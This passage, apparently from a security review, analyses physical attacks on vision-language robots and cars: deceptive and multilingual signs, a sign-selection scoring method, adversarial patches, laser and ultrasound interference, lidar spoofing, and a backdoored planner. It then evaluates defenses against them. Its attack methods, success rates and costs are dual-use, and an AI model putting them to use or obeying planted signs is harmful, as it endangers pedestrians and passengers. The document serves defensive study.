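An attacker can translate a sign with almost no effort, but a defender who blocks signs by their wording has to recognize the same message in every language the robot can read. A list of forbidden phrases would quickly become unmanageable. If a robot reads 50 languages, a two-word instruction has 50 versions, or 2,500 if each word can be in a different language. With the same mixing, a four-word instruction has more than six million. The mixed Spanish and English sign suggests that at least some of these mixtures work.

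This is a strong argument against lists, but a weaker one against other filters. A sign can mislead a robot only if the robot's model can interpret it, and a model that can interpret a sentence can usually translate it. The defender could have the model transcribe all the text in view and translate it into English, then apply one filter to the result. The filter would cover roughly the languages that attackers can use, without anyone having to list them. It would still make mistakes, and the defender would have to check in each language that it lets genuine signs through. A model might also act on a sign that it failed to transcribe. But the defender's work would grow much more slowly than the number of possible signs.

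Official road signs in a given city use one or two known languages, so a car could follow an even simpler rule and refuse driving instructions in any other language. It would rarely miss anything useful. Attackers would then have to go back to the local language, but the rule would not stop attacks written in it. The rule could also be a problem for a robot that has to help whoever it meets in a disaster zone.

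A defense that judges the robot's action doesn't depend on the language of the attack. If a separate system stops the car from turning into pedestrians, it does so whether the instruction to turn was in English, Chinese, a mixture, or a translation nobody anticipated. Burbano and colleagues make the related argument that filtering text can't be enough, and that a robot has to decide whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and mission.

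The second half of that condition is harder to meet than the first. Sensors can detect that a roof is covered in debris or that a person is in the road. But the drone that followed the wrong car because it had a police department's name on it did nothing physically dangerous, and neither does a delivery robot that turns back at a "street closed" sign. To catch these attacks, a defender has to work out whether the text is true or whether its author has any authority, and the language of the text may matter again for that. Translating an attack therefore gives attackers little help in causing crashes when a robot's actions are well checked, but more help in diverting or delaying robots.

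### Would anyone notice?

Burbano and colleagues tried other languages partly because English-speaking bystanders might read an English sign and report it. A sign they can't read should be less conspicuous. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it on people, and they acknowledge that Chinese and Spanish speakers can still read the signs. Many people in California, where they work, read Spanish. The mixed-language sign may not solve this, since someone who knows either language can read half of it.

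A passer-by who can read a poster telling traffic to proceed may still take it for a roadworks sign or an advertisement, and only someone who knows that text can control robots has a reason to report it. Where foreign-language signs are rare, one might attract more attention than an English sign. There may be nobody on a roof to notice a sign in either language.

An attacker also faces a trade-off in choosing a language. A sign that fewer people can read is less likely to be reported, but the robot's model was probably trained on less text in that language. Models handle widely spoken languages such as Spanish and Chinese well, but many residents of a large city can read them too.

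Being noticed matters to the attacker only if somebody removes the sign before the robot arrives. The sign's language will hardly matter if it is held up for ten seconds as a car approaches, but it might matter a good deal if the sign has to stay on a wall for weeks and attack every delivery robot that passes. Each day without a complaint exposes more robots to the sign without further work by the attacker.

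## What happens to an attack in the physical world

A sign designed to mislead every robot on a street has to be printed, and a printer can't reproduce every color on a screen, which could weaken signs that depend on color. The robot then sees the sign from different distances and angles, in changing light, through a shaking camera and perhaps with a parked van in the way. Attacks can still work despite some of these obstacles. CHAI's printed signs misled GPT-4o about nine times in ten in a university corridor, and a DURA patch stopped a real robot arm. But both tests took place indoors, under conditions the researchers chose.

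### Choosing a sign without querying the robot

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can't query the robot and doesn't know what its operator has asked it to do. The attacker knows only public facts, such as the name the model responds to. Because the attacker can't test signs on the robot, the attack program looks for one that almost any model should be able to read.

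A language model first writes 100 candidate texts. The program puts each one on an everyday object, such as a paper bag, and pastes the object into pictures of a scene at random positions, sizes and angles. An open model, Llama 3.2 11B, then tries to read the text back. A candidate's score is

L = −(1/K) × Σ_j Σ_b log p_jb

where K is the number of pictures and p_jb is the probability the model gives to the correct word b in picture j. If the model gives the two words of a sign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, that picture adds 0.33 to the sum. If the sign is blurred and the probabilities drop to 0.5 and 0.2, it adds 2.3. The program picks the text with the lowest score. Because the formula adds up the words instead of averaging them, it favors short texts. It also measures only legibility, though the more legible texts did tend to succeed more often.

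The program chooses where to put the sign by running video of the scene through CLIP and finding the area that gets the most attention over time. It excludes places that are out of reach or illegal to use. In one physical test, the same sign succeeded 70%, 82% and 87% of the time in three positions.

Ling and colleagues tested attacks on ten models from around 2024 in two simulators, one of a city and one of building interiors. The models answered questions, planned tasks and gave directions. Attack success rates were mostly above 70% and reached 98%, but the rates for Claude 3.5 Haiku were between 16% and 35%, perhaps because that model was worse at reading text in images.

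These rates probably overstate the attack's success. A trial counted as a success if the attacker's target word appeared anywhere in the output, even if the model mentioned the word while declining to obey. A navigating robot may also output a word like "stop" for reasons unrelated to the sign, and the researchers don't report how often that happened with no sign in view.

The study also tested signs in Chinese, French and Spanish. Against GPT-4o, they succeeded 87% to 88% of the time, compared with 95% for signs in English. They worked less often against the other five models. Against GPT-4 Turbo, for example, the success rate fell from 98% in English to between 19% and 24%. Translating a sign so that passers-by can't read it may therefore remove most of its effect, depending on the model.

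### Distance, angle, light and blur

The researchers then put printed signs in front of a small robot vehicle that sent its camera images to one of six models. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the six.

| Condition | Easiest | Intermediate | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 81–99% at 1 m | 50–89% at 3 m | 5–36% at 5 m |
| Viewing angle | 67–99% head-on | 53–82% at 45° | 3–31% at 60° |
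| Light | 61–100% by day | 62–98% at dusk | 55–97% at night |
| Blur from the ground surface | 67–99% on smooth floors | 64–82% on brick and stone | 25–55% on grass |

The table shows that light made little difference, but most attempts failed at five meters or at a steep angle. Those failures don't fit the paper's description of the attack as highly robust to changes in viewpoint. The researchers also varied one condition at a time, while a robot in the street meets several at once. If the losses multiplied, an attack on GPT-4o using a sign seen from four meters, at 45° and with moderate blur would succeed about 44% of the time. Nobody tested partly covered signs.

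Distance matters so much because a sign's share of the image shrinks with the square of the distance. In the simulated city, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o 92% of the time when the object carrying the text filled 13% of the image, and 8% of the time when it filled 3%. Roughly doubling the distance is enough to cause that drop.

An attacker can make up for distance with a bigger sign. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 meters per second, so a sign that works from up to four meters away would affect it for about 0.3 seconds. To affect it for three seconds, the sign must be ten times as wide and ten times as tall. A sign 30 centimeters across would have to be three meters across, which makes it much harder to carry and put up, and more likely to attract complaints. Delivery robots are easier targets because they move slowly and pass close to walls.

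Some of these losses may shrink even if attackers do nothing. Rotating the text by 45° in simulation sharply reduced success rates, although volunteers could still read it perfectly well. A newer model that reads tilted text as well as people do would remove that obstacle, and a sharper camera would make signs legible from farther away.

### One look or a whole approach

A robot moving toward a sign may query its model many times before it acts. Whether this helps the attacker depends on how the robot uses the model's outputs.

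Suppose a robot using GPT-4o queries it at five, four, three, two and one meters from a sign. In the physical test, the success rates at these distances were 36%, 70%, 82%, 91% and 93%. If the answers are independent and one wrong answer is enough to send the robot off course, the attack succeeds with probability

1 − (0.64 × 0.30 × 0.18 × 0.09 × 0.07) = 99.98%

If the robot acts only when all five answers agree, the probability is

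0.36 × 0.70 × 0.82 × 0.91 × 0.93 = 17%

An average of 74% per picture can therefore mean near-certain success over a whole approach or probable failure.

But the answers aren't independent, because successive pictures show the same sign to the same model in almost the same light. At the opposite extreme from independence, approaches differ only in how good the conditions are, and a sign that fools the model at one distance also fools it at every closer one. All five answers are then wrong in the 36% of approaches where the first is wrong, and at least one is wrong in the 93% where the last is wrong.

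| What it takes to mislead the robot | Independent answers | Fully dependent answers |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | 99.98% | 93% |
| Three wrong answers out of five | 92% | 82% |
| Five wrong answers | 17% | 36% |

Real robots should fall somewhere between the two columns. Dependence between answers hurts the attacker a little when one wrong answer is enough. It helps the attacker a lot when the robot waits for agreement, because asking the same model about nearly the same picture again is a weak check. An engineer who multiplied the five rates would conclude that a robot that waits for agreement goes wrong on one approach in six, when the true figure could be more than one in three.

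### Cars that remember signs

Commercial cars with traffic-sign recognition also capture each sign many times, and they are much harder to fool than laboratory models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested published attacks on four cars. The attack failed in 28 of 30 tests. The attacks were developed on academic models, so some probably failed because they transferred poorly to the cars' systems.

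Another reason may be that three of the four cars stored the locations of signs they had seen. If a car recognizes a speed limit once and stores it, later misreadings don't erase it, so an attacker has to keep the car from recognizing the sign during the entire approach. Suppose the approach has ten stretches and the attack works on each one 90% of the time. If the stretches are independent, the attack hides the sign for the whole approach only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

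Memory has the opposite effect on a fake sign, because the car stores the fake after a single misreading. A fake that works on 10% of stretches would succeed on 65% of approaches. The researchers' formulas multiply the rates for successive stretches as if they were independent, which probably makes hiding a sign look harder than it is and planting a fake one look easier.

These cars match signs to a fixed list and don't follow written sentences, so the results are weak evidence of how a commercial robot with a VLM would respond to a deceptive sign. A deceptive sign is more like a fake traffic sign than a hidden one. If a robot stored its VLM's false conclusion that a road was closed, that one error could affect it long after the sign had left its view.

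### Lasers, radio waves and ultrasound

Interfering with sensors avoids the problem of legibility. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu and colleagues tested this kind of attack on four VLAs using a method they call "Real-Sim-Real". They first recorded how a laser, a projector and sound equipment affected real sensors, and took the effects of electromagnetic interference and laser-made stripes from earlier publications. They then reproduced the effects in software at three strengths and ran the VLAs on simulated LIBERO tasks. Finally, they used the settings found in simulation to attack a real Franka arm that was moving blocks.

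In simulation, the strongest laser blinding stopped OpenVLA from completing any task. π0 and π0-FAST, which also resisted most transferred patches, held up much better in simulation but not on the real arm. The table gives the share of tasks completed. The simulated figures are averages over four types of task at the highest laser strength.

| Interference | π0, simulated | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, simulated | π0-FAST, real arm |
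|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 10 of 10 | 86% | 10 of 10 |
| Laser blinding | 53% | 0 of 10 | 61% | 0 of 10 |
| Projected image | 91% | 1 of 10 | 84% | 0 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic, color stripes | 93% | 6 of 10 | 84% | 0 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic, cut-off image | 76% | 0 of 10 | 76% | 0 of 10 |
| Laser, color stripes | 76% | 3 of 10 | 78% | 0 of 10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 61% | 1 of 10 | 68% | 0 of 10 |

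The real results matched the simulated ones for OpenVLA, which failed in both, but not for these two models, although Lu and colleagues describe the results as strongly aligned. A manufacturer that had tested π0-FAST only in simulation would have expected a projected image to do almost no harm, but the real arm failed every time. The gap is too large to put down to chance, even with only ten trials per attack, though the models may have been fragile because the researchers had trained them for the real task on just one hour of recordings. Physical conditions usually weaken printed attacks, but here the physical version did more damage than the simulated one.

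The attacks on microphones had more varied results. Drowning out the operator's instruction cut π0 to 0 of 10 tasks but left OpenVLA-OFT at 7 of 10, close to its normal 8. With an injected voice command, OpenVLA-OFT completed no tasks, while π0 and π0-FAST each completed 9 of 10.

The failures included dropped objects and collisions, not just harmless stoppages. To cause them, an attacker needs specialized equipment, such as a laser or an ultrasonic speaker, within range of the robot. But the attacker needs no knowledge of the model and needs to search only for a suitable attack strength, so making queries easier to run does little to help this kind of attacker.

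### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car

Driverless cars also rely on lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. An attacker can fire laser pulses at the sensor to make it detect false objects or miss real ones. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) argues that such attacks are hard to sustain against moving vehicles because the attacker must aim precisely, time the pulses tightly and keep the laser on the sensor. Earlier demonstrations had worked only at speeds up to 5 km/h and distances up to 15 meters.

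In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, another 2025 NDSS paper, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues greatly extended both limits. At 100 meters, an aiming error of one degree misses by about 1.7 meters. Their device therefore uses an infrared camera to find the lidar by its laser light, and a precise motor turns the attacking lasers to follow it. On a private road, the device tracked a car at 60 km/h from 110 meters away. It hid a pedestrian from the car's detection software at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 meters away, which is the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time.

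The evidence that attacks work on newer lidars is weaker. Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses so that they can recognize their own reflections. At 60 km/h, a modified attack on one of these succeeded 100% of the time beyond 40 meters but 50% of the time between 20 and 30 meters. In that closer range, the software missed the pedestrian 51% of the time even without an attack, so the attack may have added nothing at the distance where the car had to brake.

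The device's parts cost $2,300. The researchers also used a $6,700 signal generator, $3,000 of power supplies and a $1,700 laptop, for a total of $13,700. They say a $400 instrument could replace the generator after some engineering work, which would cut the total to $7,400. Both totals are far above the estimated $11 for a CHAI search, and the attacker has to bring the device to every attack.

In Sato and colleagues' complete test, a vehicle running the open-source system Autoware drove into an inflatable car at 5 km/h and stopped for a nonexistent wall at 15 km/h. They did not test a commercial robotaxi. The newest vehicle from Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, carries 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars, according to The Next Web (2026). The extra lidars may not help much, because the researchers expect only one of them to cover each area. The laser would not affect the cameras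 and radars, but only a test could establish whether the car would give their data priority over the lidar's.

Other attacks on lidar are simpler but have been shown only in easier conditions. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) hid objects with electromagnetic interference at a success rate above 80%, but only within four meters of the sensor. The test vehicle stayed below 10 km/h for safety, so the attack may also work at higher speeds. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) placed ordinary mirrors of up to 0.6 square meters in front of a car running Autoware and caused detection errors that led to unsafe driving decisions. Mirrors are more worrying than lasers in one respect, since they are cheap and, like signs, keep working after the attacker leaves.

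### Costs that computing doesn't lower

Putting up a hundred signs costs $2,000 at the $20 per placement assumed earlier, and it takes many hours of work. If queries became ten times cheaper, the attacker would save about $10 on the $11 search and nothing on the placements.

The risk of getting caught also grows with every trip. Suppose each placement has a 1% chance of leading police to the attacker. If the placements are independent, the chance of being caught at least once in a hundred placements is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If being caught costs $5,000 in fines and legal fees, the risk adds an average of $50 to the cost of each placement, more than the materials and travel.

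Driverless cars raise this risk because they film their surroundings. In 2024, San Francisco police arrested a suspect over three attacks on Waymo cars and later tied the suspect to 17 more tire slashings, KQED reported. Prosecutors said the robotaxis' cameras had filmed the suspect. Repeated attacks give investigators more footage to compare, so once police have a suspect, the risks of separate placements add up faster than the simple calculation implies. Companies may also call the police. In July 2026, Waymo alerted officers in San Mateo to suspected criminal activity by two teenage passengers, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026).

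Footage doesn't always identify the attacker, however. A burglar used a Waymo as a getaway car in January 2026, and police had no suspect months later, according to TechSpot's *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* (2026). Someone who puts up a sign can also be harder to identify than someone who slashes a tire, because there may be no robot nearby when the sign goes up. The camera on a robot that arrives later will record the sign, but not necessarily the person who left it.

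### What people have done to robotaxis

Researchers ran the experiments described so far on their own equipment, and Sato and colleagues warned car companies before publishing. Attacks on robotaxis on public streets have been much cruder.

The closest case to an attack on a robot's perception involves traffic cones. Since Waymo opened its Denver service in September 2026, a man has stopped its cars about 30 times by pulling up in front of them, boxing them in with cones and throwing eggs. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, explains that the cars treat cones as marking areas they must not enter. Waymo put its total cost at roughly $2,000. The man's motive is unknown, but his car is registered to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride service, according to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026).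 According to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, the district attorney's office declined to press charges because it saw no damage, and in early December it was still unclear whether police could charge him.

Protesters have also used cones to immobilize robotaxis. Whether such an act is a prank, a protest or a crime depends partly on the damage. San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with four counts of vandalism over acts in July 2025 that allegedly included jumping on a Waymo's hood and putting a cone on its sensors. They sought to keep him in custody until trial, citing public safety and other pending cases.

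Other cases were plainly malicious but involved no deception. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*, two men stopped a Waymo in San Francisco in May 2026 by standing in its way and grabbing its bumper, then smashed it while it stayed in place with a passenger inside. Police in Los Angeles arrested a man in July over an attack that a bystander had filmed, according to MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026). The Santa Monica Daily Press describes a group that tore a door off an empty Waymo and broke its windows; no one was arrested.

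None of these attackers needed a search program. A cone works on every car in the fleet, and Waymo can't train its cars to ignore cones because they have to obey legitimately placed ones. For someone who only wants to stop a robotaxi, an optimized sign is more trouble than the alternatives, however little computing the search takes. An optimized sign becomes useful to an attacker who wants to send a robot to a particular place, or to be far away when the robot arrives.

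## What defenders can do before and during operation

A robot's maker can run an attacker's search before the robot goes on sale. Burbano and colleagues built CHAI from two tools for analyzing and testing AI-based systems. They used Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes with random elements, to define which wordings and colors a sign could have. They then used VerifAI to search these options with a modified cross-entropy method. A maker could use the same setup and count every sign that works as a failed test.

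The maker can also test the complete robot without risking arrest. But an attacker needs only one sign that serves one purpose, while the maker has to look for signs that could cause any harmful outcome in any kind of place. Covering 20 outcomes in 50 kinds of place would take 1,000 searches, or about $11,000 at the earlier estimate of $11 per CHAI search. Most companies could afford this, though they would have to repeat it for each new version of the model. Even then, a search could miss a sign that works.

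Fixing what the search finds is harder. The search produces a sign that works but doesn't show why, and the engineer has no line of code to rewrite. The maker can retrain the model, clean up the images before they reach the model, or check the robot's decisions before it acts on them. A maker that rents a commercial VLM may not be able to retrain it.

### Training on attacks

In *adversarial training*, engineers add attacked inputs to the training data and train the model to respond as if the attack weren't there. Xu and colleagues, who developed the EDPA patch, did this for the vision encoder of OpenVLA. Their training adjusts the encoder to minimize

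α × ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + (1 − α) × ‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖²

where E₀ is the original encoder, E is the retrained one, v is a clean image and v′ is the same image with a patch. The first term keeps the features of clean images as they were, so that the rest of the model still works without retraining. The second pulls the features of the patched image toward those of the clean one. Xu and colleagues weighted the two equally. They used every intermediate patch from the attack program, and restarted the program from random colors every 1,000 steps so that the encoder would not just learn to resist one patch.

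The table shows how often OpenVLA then failed its simulated tasks, averaged over four types of task. UPA and UADA are older patch attacks that the training did not use.

| Patch in view | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 27% |
| Random noise | 47% | 27% |
| EDPA (used in training) | 100% | 66% |
| UPA | 97% | 61% |
| UADA | 97% | 78% |

Retraining barely reduced the model's ordinary performance and made noise patches harmless. Optimized patches had almost always made the model fail, and after retraining they still usually did. On long tasks, the retrained model failed between 87% and 97% of the time.

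Lu and colleagues tried the same idea against sensor interference in *Phantom Menace*. They retrained four VLAs on data in which 30% of the examples contained simulated camera interference, chosen at random from six types. OpenVLA, the most fragile of the four, improved the most. The table shows the share of tasks it completed at medium attack strength.

| Interference | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
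| None | 77% | 74% |
| Laser blinding | 53% | 70% |
| Projected image | 42% | 45% |
| Electromagnetic, color stripes | 43% | 62% |
| Electromagnetic, cut-off image | 4% | 16% |
| Laser, color stripes | 24% | 68% |
| Ultrasound blur | 0% | 44% |

The training helped a lot against blur and laser stripes but hardly at all against projected images. The other models had less room to improve, although OpenVLA-OFT went from 68% to 97% under ultrasound blur. Lu and colleagues report that ordinary performance fell by about 3%. That fits OpenVLA, but the average loss across all four models in their results is only 1.4 percentage points.

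### Attacks the training left out

Lu and colleagues tested their retrained models on the same six types of interference they had trained them on, so the results don't show how the models would handle other types. They describe the models as robust to "out-of-distribution" disturbances, by which they mean disturbances unlike the original training data.

Xu and colleagues' results are more informative because two of their three attacks were not used in retraining the model. The failure rate fell by 36 points for UPA, slightly more than for the attack used in retraining, but by only 19 points for UADA. So some of the protection carries over to other patches, but nobody can tell in advance how much.

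Training a robot's model to resist one kind of disturbance seems to give little protection against other kinds. *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (Guo, Wu and colleagues) tested VLAs under 17 disturbances affecting their actions, instructions, surroundings or observations. VLAs hardened against visual disturbances were no more robust to the other kinds. A maker would therefore have to train against each kind separately, and would learn about some kinds only after an attacker had used them.

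None of these experiments covered deceptive signs, and Burbano and colleagues leave adversarial training against them to future work. That training should be harder than training against patches, because a patch is never useful and a model can safely learn to ignore all of them. A "go" sign can be right when a road worker holds it and wrong when it hangs beside a crosswalk full of people. The training data would need many pairs of scenes like these, with the same words on both signs, or the model might learn to ignore signs.

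### Removing a patch from the picture

A maker that can't retrain its model can try to remove patches from the camera images while the robot works. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this using the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to its output. A patch tends to draw attention away from the relevant objects.

Their program looks for regions that hold the model's attention over time, discounting the robot's own arm, which it locates from the joint readings. It then tries nine edits on each suspicious region, such as graying it out, blurring it or filling it in from the surroundings, and checks how the model responds. An edit qualifies only if it draws attention away from the region and a different type of edit leaves the model's attention to the rest of the scene much the same. Among qualifying edits, the program favors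 those that also make the model more certain of its next movement. It repeats the process every 20 steps and reconsiders its earlier choices.

Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM on OpenVLA in simulation. The table gives the share of runs in which the arm completed its task.

| What was added to the scene | No defense | With RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 68% |
| A plain gray square | 68% | 59% |
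| A UADA patch with its pixels scrambled | 70% | 61% |
| A UADA patch | 0% | 53% |

Task success with the defense was between 38% and 55% against three other patch attacks. The defense barely helped a second VLA, NORA, raising its task success under attack from 37% to 40%.

Whether RECLAIM is worth running depends on how often attacks happen. It raises success by 53 points when there is a patch and lowers it by about one when nothing unusual is in view. If all failures are equally bad, it helps overall once more than about 2% of runs involve a patch. On long tasks, the gain is 38 points and the loss is 20, so more than a third of runs would have to involve a patch. The 20-point loss was measured on only 20 clean runs with each setup, but it is probably real, because success on long tasks also fell by 25 points with each of the harmless squares. Running this defense all the time would do more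 harm than good on a robot that hardly ever encounters a patch, unless the failures caused by patches are much worse than ordinary ones.

RECLAIM also roughly doubles the average time per step, to 0.55 seconds. This average includes a pause of nearly six seconds every 20 steps, when the program tries out its edits. The pause is harmless in a simulator, where the simulation stops too, and perhaps also for a robot arm on a table. But a car at 50 km/h would travel about 80 meters in that time.

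### What a certificate promises

Training and patch removal help against the attacks that researchers have tested. A *certified* defense has a proof covering every patch up to a stated size, regardless of its pattern or how the attacker made it.

*PatchGuard* (2020) set out a general way to defend image classifiers against adversarial patches. It uses a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. The program then masks features that contribute suspiciously strong evidence. If an attacker makes the corrupted features strong, the program removes them, and if they are weak, they don't change the result. This design moderately reduced accuracy because the network never considers the image as a whole.

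DetectorGuard extended the idea to object detectors, which can miss objects such as pedestrians because of a patch. It runs a second check for signs of an object and raises an alert if the ordinary detector's output doesn't explain them. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), this reduces normal performance by less than 1%. But the alert only signals that something is wrong, and the robot still needs a way to respond.

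A VLA outputs movements instead of labels, which makes certification harder because two good movements are rarely identical. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) solves this by covering parts of the image and checking how much the movement changes. Suppose an image has a left, a middle and a right part, with a patch on the right. If the program covers the right part first, the movement hardly changes when it also covers the left or the middle, so the program accepts that movement. If it covers the left part first, the patch is still visible and the movement is wrong. Covering the right part as well removes the patch and changes the movement a lot, so the program rejects the first movement.

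The program accepts the movement A_i, made with region i covered, only if

d(A_ij, A_i) ≤ τ × Q_ij for every second region j

where A_ij is the movement with both regions covered, d measures the difference between two movements, Q_ij is roughly the largest difference that covering this pair makes in ordinary scenes, and τ is a tolerance. The proof is short. Some second region must cover the patch completely, so any accepted movement is close to one that the model would have chosen without the patch in view. An attacker can get a movement accepted only if the patch has little effect on it.

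With this defense, four VLAs completed between 84% and 94% of simulated tasks under patch attacks. Between 62% and 94% of runs both succeeded and passed the test at every decision. On a real arm with ten trials per condition, the robot succeeded nine times without a patch, four times with one, and six times with a patch and the defense, though the difference between four and six could easily be luck. Only three of the six successful runs with the defense were certified.

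The certificate guarantees only that the robot moves much as it would have without the patch, so a certified model that drops cups when no one is attacking it will still drop them.

It also applies only to patches that appear small enough in the camera image. Covers 75 pixels wide, placed at intervals of 38 pixels, will hide any patch up to 38 pixels wide. The patches in Xu and colleagues' experiments were 50 pixels wide. Hiding those requires an interval of at most 26 pixels, which raises the number of covers from 25 to 49 in a 224-pixel image. Each decision then takes at least 51 model queries, and up to 2,451 if the program rejects every option at the last comparison. At ten queries a second, that is between five seconds and four minutes, unless the robot runs them in parallel. Patches also grow in the image as the robot approaches, so one that is 38 pixels wide at two meters is 76 pixels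 wide at one meter.

The last limit is the most serious for machines that read signs. The proof doesn't depend on what the patch looks like, so it covers small deceptive signs, and Burbano and colleagues suggest research into provable defenses of this sort. But it also covers genuine signs. If a road worker holds up a stop sign and nothing else in the scene calls for stopping, the car's model outputs a decision to drive on when the sign is covered. Covering a second region doesn't change that output, so the program certifies the decision to drive on. A decision to stop would fail the test because it depends on one small region. The method therefore suits a robot arm much better than a driverless car.

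### Filtering the text

A maker could instead defend specifically against attacks that use text. Samarakoon and colleagues tried three simple defenses against their printed notes: a defensive instruction in the model's prompt, a second stage that verifies the plan, and software that masks text in the image before the model receives it. All three made the attacks succeed much less often, but how well each worked depended on the model.

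Burbano and colleagues argue that such measures work only in tightly controlled settings. A household speaker can be limited to commands from members of the household, because the list of people to trust is fixed. A driverless car or a robot in a disaster zone can't authenticate everyone who might have a good reason to direct it. Removing all text would take away much of the reason for using a VLM. As an example, they point to videos of driverless cars struggling to understand road workers with signs.

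*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested vision-language models on scenes from robot manipulation, driving and emergency landing, in which some signs were helpful and others misleading. Six existing defenses made the models much less useful because they tended to reject helpful signs along with misleading ones. Models without a defense often made little use of signs, and those with better spatial perception followed misleading signs more readily than helpful safety warnings.

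The same study proposes a system of several AI agents that weighs the sign against the rest of the scene without favoring either. It preserved more than 95% of the helpful cues and cut the success rate of misleading signs to about 3%. This is the best published answer to Burbano and colleagues' objection, though an attacker who can put up 30 signs might still expect one to work. The system also has a certificate based on *randomized smoothing*, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input. Such certificates usually cover only small changes to an input, so they would not rule out a sign with completely different wording.

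In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) changed a few characters in an operator's typed instruction so that the robot performed a different task. They then tested several filters that clean up the instruction before it reaches the VLA π0.5.

| Cleanup | Attack success | Normal performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 100% |
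| Standardizing spaces | 84% | 99% |
| Removing punctuation | 58% | 99% |
| Correcting spelling | 32% | 97% |
| Replacing with the nearest approved command | 7% | 94% |

Replacing each instruction with the nearest one from an approved list left the attacker few options and reduced normal performance by only about 6%. A warehouse could treat signs this way, letting its robots respond only to a dozen approved messages. Conventional traffic-sign recognition already works much like this. But an attacker can print a copy of an approved sign, and the robot can no longer handle a message that nobody anticipated.

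### Checking the action

Burbano and colleagues advise that a robot should judge whether an instruction suits its situation, and part of that needs no AI. A robot can use signs to make decisions without letting them override a collision check. In the corridor experiment, GPT-4o's output included a warning that the robot might hit something, but the model sent it forward anyway. A simple distance sensor wired to the brakes would have stopped the robot regardless of how the model interpreted the sign.

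Such a check makes attacks harder if it fails for different reasons than the model does. Suppose a sign misleads a drone's VLM 90% of the time and a depth sensor overlooks debris on 2% of roofs. If the two failures are independent, the drone lands in the debris 1.8% of the time. To do better, an attacker has to deceive the depth sensor too, which takes the kind of equipment and effort that lidar attacks require.

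A second camera is a weaker check because the same patch or laser may affect both. Xu and colleagues put a separate patch in front of each camera on two VLAs that use two cameras. Failure rates rose by 62 points for OpenVLA-OFT and 31 points for π0, compared with 75 for the single-camera OpenVLA. The models differ in other ways, so the extra camera may not explain all of the difference. Lu and colleagues' real arm also had two cameras, and laser blinding stopped all four models every time. Comparing the image with the robot's joint sensors, as described earlier for transferable patches, is a better check because a picture can't change those sensors' readings.

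Maps can provide another independent check. A car can give less weight to a speed limit sign that contradicts its map, and a drone operator can list the roofs suitable for emergency landings in advance, so that an attacker can't add one by putting up a sign. But maps don't show roadworks or accidents, which is where signs matter most.

A maker could also adopt a rule that text may make the robot more cautious but never less. A sign could then stop a car but not send it through a crosswalk. Attackers could mostly only delay the machine, which they can already do with a traffic cone. The rule is riskier for a drone with a failing battery. If the drone has two roofs to choose from, and its depth sensor makes it reject one while a sign makes it reject the other, which is clear, it has nowhere to land. For such machines, the safest response to a suspicious sign may be to ignore it and rely on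 other sensors.

Collision checks can't catch plans in which every movement is physically safe but the result is harmful. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense against such plans. The threat it addresses is not signs but a planner that an attacker has already corrupted, for instance with a hidden trigger that makes it produce harmful plans. In one example, a robot pours bleach into a cup, carries the cup to a table and later uses it to serve coffee. None of these three actions looks like an attack by itself, and many harmless steps separate them.

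PROTEA uses a separate language model as a judge. PROTEA first removes irrelevant objects from a description of the robot's surroundings. The judge then assesses one action at a time, and the robot stops if the judge finds an action malicious. After each approved action, another call to the language model updates the description. If the robot has put bleach in a cup of coffee, for example, the description includes the bleach when the judge assesses the action of serving it.

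To test this, Altaweel and colleagues inserted 91 harmful behaviors into ordinary household plans drawn from a set of 750. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. For comparison, they also had six language models judge each plan in one go. At least 90% of the plans these models flagged were harmful, but some missed a large share of the harmful plans. Size didn't explain the difference, since the small GPT-4o-mini missed fewer than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

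A judge like this could help against deceptive signs because it can reject a bad plan whatever the cause. It also works from a written description instead of the camera image, so a sign's words can't influence it directly unless the description includes them. But PROTEA relies on an accurate description. If a sign has caused the robot's perception system to record a cluttered roof as clear, the judge will approve the landing. PROTEA also needs a written plan, which many VLAs don't produce.

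False alarms may be a bigger obstacle than missed attacks. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful plans and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one plan in 10,000 is harmful. For every harmful plan it catches, it stops the robot about 110 times by mistake. An owner would probably switch the judge off. The judge is also slow, because a plan with 30 actions takes about 60 calls to a language model.

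### Limiting queries

Companies that sell access to a VLM could try to stop attackers while they are still searching for an attack that works. They can limit how many queries a customer makes, withhold confidence scores, and look for suspicious patterns, such as CHAI's repeated photographs, which should be fairly easy to recognize.

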